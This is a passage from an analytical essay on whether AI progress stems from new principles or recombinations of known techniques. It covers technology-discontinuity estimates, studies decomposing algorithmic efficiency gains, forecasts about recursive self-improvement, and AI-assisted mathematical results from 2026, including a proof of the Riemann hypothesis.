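The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with a list that wasn't made with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, whether each had ever advanced suddenly. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the possible jumps as big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

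This sample is closer to random, but the judgments are rougher. Sempere didn't require numerical data, and he acknowledged that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. His big jumps also have very different causes, including the polymerase chain reaction, the wartime rush to develop radar, and the speed at which Henry Ford's factories produced cars. For aviation, he credited the Wright brothers, "who were more analytical and capable than any before them". He was less sure about the steam engine and rated its possible jump as only medium.

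Sempere then guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or about 8 percent, which he rounded to 10 percent.

One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same search. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while the 32 percent was the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large, robust one. The researcher also noted that, of the eight technologies both projects had examined, Sempere had rated seven as plausible big jumps and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. That is 43 percent, so Sempere's guess of a third may have been slightly low, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

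The researcher also argued that broad categories make jumps look more common. "Robotics", for example, covers many more technologies than "condoms". Suppose a category contains ten technologies, each with an independent 3 percent chance of ever having a big jump. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. A survey of such categories would therefore find jumps in about 26 percent of them, even though jumps were rare for any single technology.

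Sempere checked this by dividing his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 percent, but medium jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29 percent versus 10. The researcher's explanation is arithmetically sound, but Sempere's data support it only for medium jumps, and the samples are small.

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
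| 53% | Trends, chosen because they looked likely to jump, with at least one jump of more than ten years |
| 32% | The same trends, with at least one robust jump of more than a century |
| 24% | Technologies on a general list that Sempere thought might have had a big jump |
| About 10% | Sempere's guess at the share of technologies that would have a robust jump of more than a century |

Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 percent for AI, based on his forecasting experience and his knowledge of the field. This is close to the 32 percent from AI Impacts only by coincidence. He thought that AI might itself be one of the broad categories, which would justify a higher rate, but that many jumps within AI might not matter for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

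All four estimates count jumps over a whole history, whatever their cause. They don't show how likely a jump is at the moment AI becomes general, or how often a technology needed a new idea.

### New principles that arrived without a jump

Several famous inventions caused little or no measured jump in performance. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. The printing press cut the time it took for book production to double from 104 years to 43, but Grace found no robust jump in the number or price of books. The laser relied on a new way of producing light, but it didn't cause a measured jump in intensity either. Instead, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew faster, from about half a percent a year before the 1940s to an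 average of 90 percent a year over the following 65 years, mostly through lasers.

Nuclear weapons broke records immediately, unlike lasers. In comments on his article about major advances, Korzekwa argues that the laser's physical advantage over other lights was at least as large as the bomb's advantage over other explosives. But early lasers were cheap to build, so physicists could start with a feeble one and improve it. The first uranium bomb used roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to make the first one work as a weapon. If he is right, the bomb's jump came from the high cost of experimenting as well as from the new physics.

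Superconductors show most clearly that a breakthrough need not produce a large jump in performance. Physicists had understood their best theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and they expected the best materials to be metal alloys. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin, which won them a Nobel Prize. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts didn't count it as a robust jump. The 140-year jump came the following year from a similar ceramic, which the 1986 discovery had made possible.

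Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including the less certain ones. Technical features, such as the temperature of superconductors, averaged 1.0. This suggests that jumps are not a good sign of new principles, since if they were, they should be most common in measures close to basic science.

The length of a jump in years of progress is no better a guide to whether it came from a new principle. The Pyramid of Djoser was a longer jump than the atomic bomb because buildings had grown so slowly before it. It was less than five times the previous record height, while the bomb was more than 2,000 times as powerful, pound for pound, as earlier explosives. A very large multiple is probably better evidence of a new principle than a large number of years, but the second telegraph was about 78 times as fast as the first without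 using a new principle.

A lasting change in the rate of improvement may be a more useful sign. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7 kelvin a year, whereas growth in ship size apparently stalled after the *Great Eastern*. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, and more spending can also speed up growth.

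A sudden jump in performance is weak evidence of a new principle, and a smooth trend is weaker evidence that there wasn't one. AI performance could rise steadily while researchers kept finding new ideas, or leap because a company spent ten times as much on the same design. Finding the cause requires looking at what the developers changed.

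## How progress in AI has come about so far

AI developers published their methods for most of the past fifteen years, so researchers can often find out what the developers changed. Five steps account for much of what people now call AI: AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2016, the transformer in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and, since 2024, models that learn to reason by trial and error. All five use neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce their errors.

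### Four steps that used known parts

AlexNet was a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in a contest for labeling photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Yann LeCun had already used a similar "convolutional" network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, to read handwritten digits in 1989. Other teams had already trained such networks on graphics chips. The newest technique was dropout, which Hinton's group had described a few months earlier. It randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep the network from just memorizing its examples. AlexNet combined these techniques in a large network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs.

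AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, is a clear example of a new combination of known techniques. Go programs had used tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game, for a decade. Other researchers had trained convolutional networks to predict experts' moves, and by the early 1990s a program had learned to play strong backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind trained one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, then used both to guide the tree search.

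GPT-3 is the closest example of progress through scaling alone. OpenAI kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but used more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. GPT-3 could translate a sentence or answer a question when given a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could do only weakly.

Developers make reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. They have it write out long solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then use reinforcement learning, a decades-old method of training by reward, to encourage the solutions that end in correct answers. By 2022 researchers had shown that models do better when they write out their steps, and that they can learn from their own successful attempts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts the benefit of early reasoning models on some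 science and mathematics tests at roughly that of training with ten times more computing power.

It also suggests that this kind of training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for solving them. The parts of this combination were available years before scaling made it useful.

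Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, divides the period differently, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). AlphaGo fits the first label well, and GPT-3 the second. AlexNet and the reasoning models fit less neatly, since both depended on larger scale and new research.

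### The transformer

Nearly all of today's leading models descend from the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language models mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. A recurrent network can lose information about words it read much earlier. It is also slow to train, because the computer must finish processing each word before starting the next.

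The transformer relates each word directly to the other words in the text, without keeping a running summary, and during training the computer can process all the words at once. Most of the transformer's parts came from earlier papers.

| Part of the transformer | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighs how much each other word matters to the current one | Recurrent translation networks, 2014 |
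| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Recurrent networks, 2016 |
| Processing without recurrence | Lets the computer handle many words at once | Convolutional translation networks, 2016 |
| Multi-head attention | Runs several attention calculations side by side | None in this form |

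Judged by its parts, the transformer is a new combination of known techniques with one modest new component. Its most distinctive feature is the absence of recurrence. Youn and colleagues' method of counting patents would also class it as a new combination, since a patent qualifies even if its list of technology codes is just a shortened version of an earlier one.

Arthur's test is harder to apply, because it depends on whether the base principle was new to the purpose. Translating text using attention without recurrence was new, and how well it worked surprised many researchers. But in 2016 another group had already used attention without recurrence for a narrower task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. "New combination" therefore seems the better label, although somebody still had to realize that recurrence was unnecessary.

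This makes the transformer hard for forecasters to use as a precedent. Someone in 2016 who predicted that known techniques would be enough to produce something like GPT-3 would have been nearly right, but they might have been badly wrong if they had predicted that enlarging the LSTM would be enough. How wrong depends on how much more efficient the transformer was than the LSTM.

### Measuring what each idea contributed

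AI researchers measure the value of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 20, the gain is 5. A study by OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

The best-known estimate for language models is much larger. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of models and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this total from the models' performance, size and training data, so the estimate doesn't show which methods were responsible.

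Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the ideas behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They trained a small transformer with modern components, then replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well.

Most of the components made little difference. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44. The Adam optimizer, a popular method for adjusting a network's parameters, gave 1.67 over a simpler method. A newer activation function, which determines how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave only 1.17, and different schedules for slowing learning changed the result by less than 5 percent.

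The components also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, the gain was only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then perform worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Swapping one part at a time would then exaggerate each part's contribution.

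Earlier studies suggested further gains of about 2x from "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), at most 3x from better data, and about 1.6x from better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76x, which is still 290 times too small.

### A lead that grows with computing power

The missing factor seems to come mostly from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict text exactly. The rest, the avoidable loss, fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

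avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. The modern transformer had an α of 0.093, and the LSTM had an α of 0.067. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM (2^(1/0.067)).

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a poor level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. By contrast, later refinements to the transformer gave a small, fairly constant gain. A transformer with several older components improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one.

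Their other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times more data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The older rule wasted little compute at first, but more as models grew.

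The next table shows the estimated gains at 2023 compute budgets. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains, which can be added.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
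| All changes together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains multiply to slightly more than 3,360 because of rounding. The first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and this gap might come from better data or from small improvements that nobody tested.

These results change what "algorithmic progress" means. If developers adopt a design once and then train it with more compute every year, its advantage over the old design will keep growing. A researcher who measures only the total efficiency gain could mistake this growth for a steady stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which each year's models use the same modern design with more compute. Efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary modern transformer.

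### How far to trust the reconstruction

The experiments were tiny by the field's standards. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. To estimate the gains in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves to amounts of compute more than ten thousand times larger than any they had tested. Epoch AI describes this as extrapolating "heroically".

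Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain over that distance. If the true difference between the transformer's slope and the LSTM's were 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. If the curves are not fixed to a point within the experiments, the range is wider, between 17 and 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain in all these cases, so their large share is better supported than the total.

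The comparison may also understate the LSTM's performance. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have published very little on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. It's unclear which developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the 3.7-fold gain from correcting it is partly hypothetical.

The 22,000-fold target is uncertain too. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that it could be about ten times too high, because the best-funded developers tend to have better methods as well as more compute. If he is right, there may be no gap left to explain. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests and found faster improvement than the 2024 study had. Its main estimate is about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty.

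Gundlach and colleagues also studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, filled part of that gap by training small models with publicly available designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest training budget, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer designs raised it 3.7-fold.

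The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the oldest design Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both suggest that design changes since then have had modest effects on efficiency. Patel and Han add that efficiency may be the wrong way to judge these changes, since many made more compute usable by keeping large training runs from breaking down. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text and still have capacity for better text.

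Most of the improvements in data were refinements. The collections that Patel and Han compared came largely from the same archive of web pages, and researchers became better at extracting and filtering the text. Refinement therefore accounted for more of the progress in the study than new designs did, but only after the transformer was introduced.

### Good ideas that look unimportant

A researcher with a small budget could easily underestimate an idea like the transformer, whose benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but would improve large ones. Researchers who test methods only on small models and keep the ones that help would miss these.

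Small-scale tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI researcher Alex Paino as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but hurt at very large ones.

Researchers may still be discovering the value of mixture of experts, a technique whose basic form dates from 1991. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought points to two studies that found gains growing with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other for large models. Their estimates differ, and the 20-fold figure comes from the smaller compute budget. If either is roughly right, the share of progress that depends on scale is even higher than 88 percent.

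It can be hard to tell what general AI still lacks, because an idea that would make a large difference could already be in print, in a paper whose small experiments showed almost no benefit. A later historian might then classify general AI as a new combination of known techniques, even though nobody at the time knew which technique mattered.

### What this means for AI that improves itself

Several papers from 2026 apply these findings to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The main question is whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips stayed fixed. Millions of automated researchers might find more clever ideas if such ideas drove past gains, but they could run short of compute if those gains depended on larger training runs.

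*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show how limited training compute could limit the gains from better methods. In the formula, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also grows.

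Another possible reading of the evidence is that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong incentive to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and might find them. We can't tell from history how many such methods exist, because few people have seriously searched for them.

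Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's group has shown "conclusively" that the usual model of progress, in which better methods help equally at every scale, is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. Epoch AI doesn't consider the argument "a slam-dunk", and concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than it had seemed, but still possible. Better data could get around the limit, since models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

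Forethought thinks the finding could be evidence for or against rapid progress on fixed compute. Working from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed, compared with every 7 months in reality, which makes such progress less likely. But if each increase in scale makes a new group of ideas worthwhile, the ideas available at today's scale could be much better than the old ones, and past rates would be a poor guide.

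The answer matters a lot because other estimates are so close to a threshold for accelerating AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an acceleration that requires AI to do a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less and less compute. The second condition holds if doubling all the research done so far at least doubles efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that it multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, just above the threshold.

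When Tadepalli varied the uncertain numbers, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, though he warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency gains affected the results more than all the other uncertainties combined. The model covers only the compute used to run automated researchers and leaves out limits on training and experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, including those limits could mean that a scenario that narrowly met the conditions no longer meets them.

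In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For progress to accelerate, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have had to raise research productivity by 15 percent, and they estimated the actual effect at about 9 percent. They also found the effect was growing.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of the steps

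The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether AI will advance in small steps or large ones. Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter most, so a small group with the right one could move far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects general AI to need many tools and a large store of knowledge, which many organizations will build up gradually. He sees no reason for AI to be "lumpier", or more dependent on a few big advances, than other fields.

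Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games and had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as a sign of how far a simple method could go. Hanson replied that it was weak evidence about general AI, because a program that needs only one powerful tool to play Go doesn't show how many tools a general intelligence needs.

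Hanson proposes using citations to test whether AI depends more heavily than other fields on a few breakthroughs. If it does, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He argues that citations are spread in much the same way across academic fields, which suggests that AI isn't unusual in this respect.

The test has the weaknesses of citation studies in general. Researchers cite the tools they use, and a widely used tool may be only slightly better than the alternative. For example, the papers that introduced the transformer and the Adam optimizer each have well over 100,000 citations, so they look similarly important by this measure. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM would have increased it by a factor of hundreds at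 the scale of 2023. Adam also makes training more stable, which this comparison doesn't capture.

The reconstruction supports Yudkowsky's view that some ideas matter far more than others. One design change accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, while most of the others contribute very little. Gundlach and colleagues expect that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs, though a single example in eleven years is little basis for predicting when the next one will come.

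Hanson's view fits better with how the large step happened. Several groups had already published the transformer's parts, and Google published the transformer itself, so competitors could use it immediately. Turning it into GPT-3 took three years and a large increase in spending. The 12-fold gain from data came from many teams making modest improvements. Ho and colleagues also find that the best models' scores on their combined scale have risen at a roughly constant rate, even though reasoning models arrived during that period.

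The transformer's advantage can be expressed in years of growth, as AI Impacts does with other technologies. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 was worth about three years of growth, far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. By this rough calculation, even the most important idea in the reconstruction didn't provide enough of an advantage for one group to gain a large lead over the others.

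The next idea comparable to the transformer could have a larger immediate effect. Training budgets in 2017 were far smaller than today's, so the transformer's advantage could grow only as spending did. A company that discovered a comparable design now could try it at full scale within months. Even so, the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets equals only about four years of growth in compute, so a sudden jump equal to decades of growth would require a much better idea.

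## Whether today's methods are enough for general AI

Gundlach and colleagues found only one idea as important as the transformer in eleven years of progress, so efficiency data can't show whether general AI needs another. Forecasters can ask AI researchers what they think is missing and, since autumn 2026, can also look at what today's systems have discovered.

### What researchers said in 2025

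In the best-known survey on this question, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. The survey covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them in academia, and its results appeared in the March 2025 *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

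The question didn't ask whether general AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, though people often cite this result as evidence that it does. A respondent who thought scaling plus a better form of memory would be enough could reasonably have answered "very unlikely". The step from the LSTM to the transformer, for example, took more than scaling but mostly combined known techniques.

"Current approaches" have also changed since the survey, which took place only six months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training after pretraining has since begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The paper still reports a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods won't reach human-level AI, though it doesn't cite a survey for this.

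### Adding to the current design or replacing it

*From AGI to ASI* is a Google DeepMind report, first published in June 2026 and updated with events from that autumn. It describes how today's models are built and used. Developers train a large transformer to predict text and other data that people have produced, then tune it, partly by reinforcement learning, and freeze its parameters. When someone uses the model, it can write out its reasoning, look up documents and run software tools.

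Today's methods lack several abilities. Models can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so researchers are trying to give them something closer to unlimited memory. Models also don't keep learning after their release, so one that handles a company's accounts for a year won't get better at it unless someone retrains it or stores notes for it. Their decisions are also still often unreliable when their own actions keep changing the situation.

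Genewein and colleagues call work on these problems "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because a large research community is already pursuing it with leading models. They expect general AI to need some of these evolutions. A paradigm shift would be a bigger change, such as a completely new architecture or a different way of adjusting the parameters. They think a shift would most likely come after researchers had stopped making progress by extending the current paradigm, and that its timing is nearly impossible to predict.

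The line between paradigm shifts and evolutions is blurry. The DeepMind report lists explicit world models, which let a system simulate the consequences of its actions, as a possible paradigm shift, but it also discusses world models among the evolutions. It counts Mamba as an evolution too, though Mamba is arguably a new architecture because it handles long texts with less computation by doing without the transformer's attention calculation. The distinction also depends on how many people are working on an idea, so attention without recurrence might have looked like a paradigm shift in 2016 and an evolution two years later.

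Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm may develop fairly smoothly into general AI, as developers add components instead of replacing the basic design. They worry most about problems that might come from learning from a fixed collection of human data. For example, a model that learns from the notes of doctors who had examined their patients could learn to write confident diagnoses without learning that the confidence came from the examinations. Such problems, including made-up facts, have become less severe in newer models, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

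The report also attributes past gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests instead that most of the gains came from the transformer. If they are right, the steady record of improvement is weaker evidence that small additions will be enough for general AI.

### The abstraction barrier

The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human data can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, argues that people form concepts by experiencing the physical world and attaching symbols to parts of it. In his view, a computer only manipulates the symbols, so it can't discover a basic concept that nobody has given it.

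Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This test is too hard to show much. Physicists made many new observations in the more than two centuries between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. A brilliant person with only the books available in 1680 would also have failed to discover general relativity. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus.

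The hypothesis also has a more practical part, which is that a new concept in physics or biology is useful only if it matches reality, and checking that requires experiments. AI could propose a thousand new theories of aging in an afternoon, but testing them in mice would still mean waiting two or three years for the mice to grow old.

Genewein and colleagues describe the barrier mainly as an obstacle to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They suggest it might keep a single system at about human level, while large groups of such systems could still achieve more. Most people never invent a concept like force or electric charge, so general AI, as usually defined, might not need to either. The barrier matters more if general AI has to do everything the best scientists can do.

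Mathematics is a good place to look for exceptions because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. The strong version of the hypothesis is wrong if AI has formed a new mathematical concept. If AI has solved famous problems only by combining known techniques, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would matter less because recombination can do more than many experts thought.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

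Prime numbers thin out irregularly as one counts higher, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below a given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to a tight limit on the estimate's error, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

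Many people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to require a deep new idea. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, reports that in March, earlier that year, the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, Tao said that it needed something beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the solution came, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

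Zador reports that mathematicians studying the proof have so far found nothing that required a new type of mathematics, so the second of Tao's two possibilities seems closer to what happened. Zador also sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Of the five, the Riemann proof had steps in the most fields (12) and the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29 percent).

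This map is only rough evidence. Zador isn't a mathematician, and software assigned the steps to fields largely from file names. The original proof was also about 17 million lines of code, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as betting that "most is unnecessary in the end". A shorter version might draw on fewer fields.

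The proof's structure also suggests that it recombines known techniques. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations that turn the estimate into the final result. The estimate uses theta lifts, Galois representations and methods from Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists had developed over decades.

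The strategy also has a precedent. In 1969 the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations in finite number systems. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, he built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution and made each zero count several times, a property called multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, the equation can have at most 100 solutions.

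Mathematicians measure multiplicity with derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives in the ordinary sense. This was a major obstacle to using Stepanov's strategy on the original problem. The new proof gets around it with long chains of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Primes up to a million require a chain of about a thousand lifts.

The Riemann proof therefore resembles the turbojet in that it arranges familiar parts in a new way. Stepanov's strategy was old but had not been used for this purpose, and in Arthur's theory, radically new technologies often come from borrowing a principle from elsewhere. The substitute for multiplicity is the best candidate for a new concept in the proof. "New combination" is the safer label for now, but a number theorist could reasonably disagree.

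If the proof does contain a new concept, AI may not deserve all the credit. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, the length of the chain. Claude also supplied much of the technical knowledge, including in areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered.

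### Judging a proof that nobody fully understands

Mathematicians are confident that the proof is correct. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists several independent checks, all successful. But the proof is 17 million lines of code, too long for a person to read, and Alpöge didn't publish an explanation in ordinary mathematical language.

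The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that these AI proofs don't. Their objection bears on the abstraction barrier, though not on whether the theorem is true. Calculus was an important concept partly because people could learn it and apply it to new problems. If the Riemann proof contains an idea that nobody can extract, it hasn't yet given mathematicians anything comparable.

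This may change quickly. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the hard part of the argument still rests on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

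Even a fully explained proof might not settle whether it contains a new concept or only recombines known ones. Every step of the Riemann proof follows from Lean's three standard axioms, so at the level of individual steps it only rearranges what mathematicians already had. But calculus also follows from those axioms, and it was a new concept in the seventeenth century. If all such results count as recombination, nothing in mathematics could disprove the abstraction barrier. A more useful test is whether mathematicians find an idea in the proof worth naming and then use it to prove other things.

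### Two results about algorithms

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, computers have done this in about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements. As Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm in October that needs very slightly fewer steps. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about n times the square root of log n in the standard model of such calculations, a result Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). For a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from 20 million to about 4.5 million.

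It is hard to say whether the new algorithm needed a new concept. In the standard model, an algorithm can only multiply numbers by constants and add them together, so every algorithm is built from known operations. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that about n log n steps are necessary if the constants stay below a fixed size. The new algorithm beats that bound, so its constants must grow with n. Theorists had known for half a century that Morgenstern's proof left this possibility open, but not how to exploit it. Proving that no faster algorithm exists is a different kind of achievement, because the proof must cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

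Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with limited flour and oven time. Researchers have had efficient methods since 1979, but their number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. A "strongly polynomial" method would need no more steps for 3.14159 kilograms of flour than for 3. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes finding such a method as one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI released AI solutions to both on November 24.

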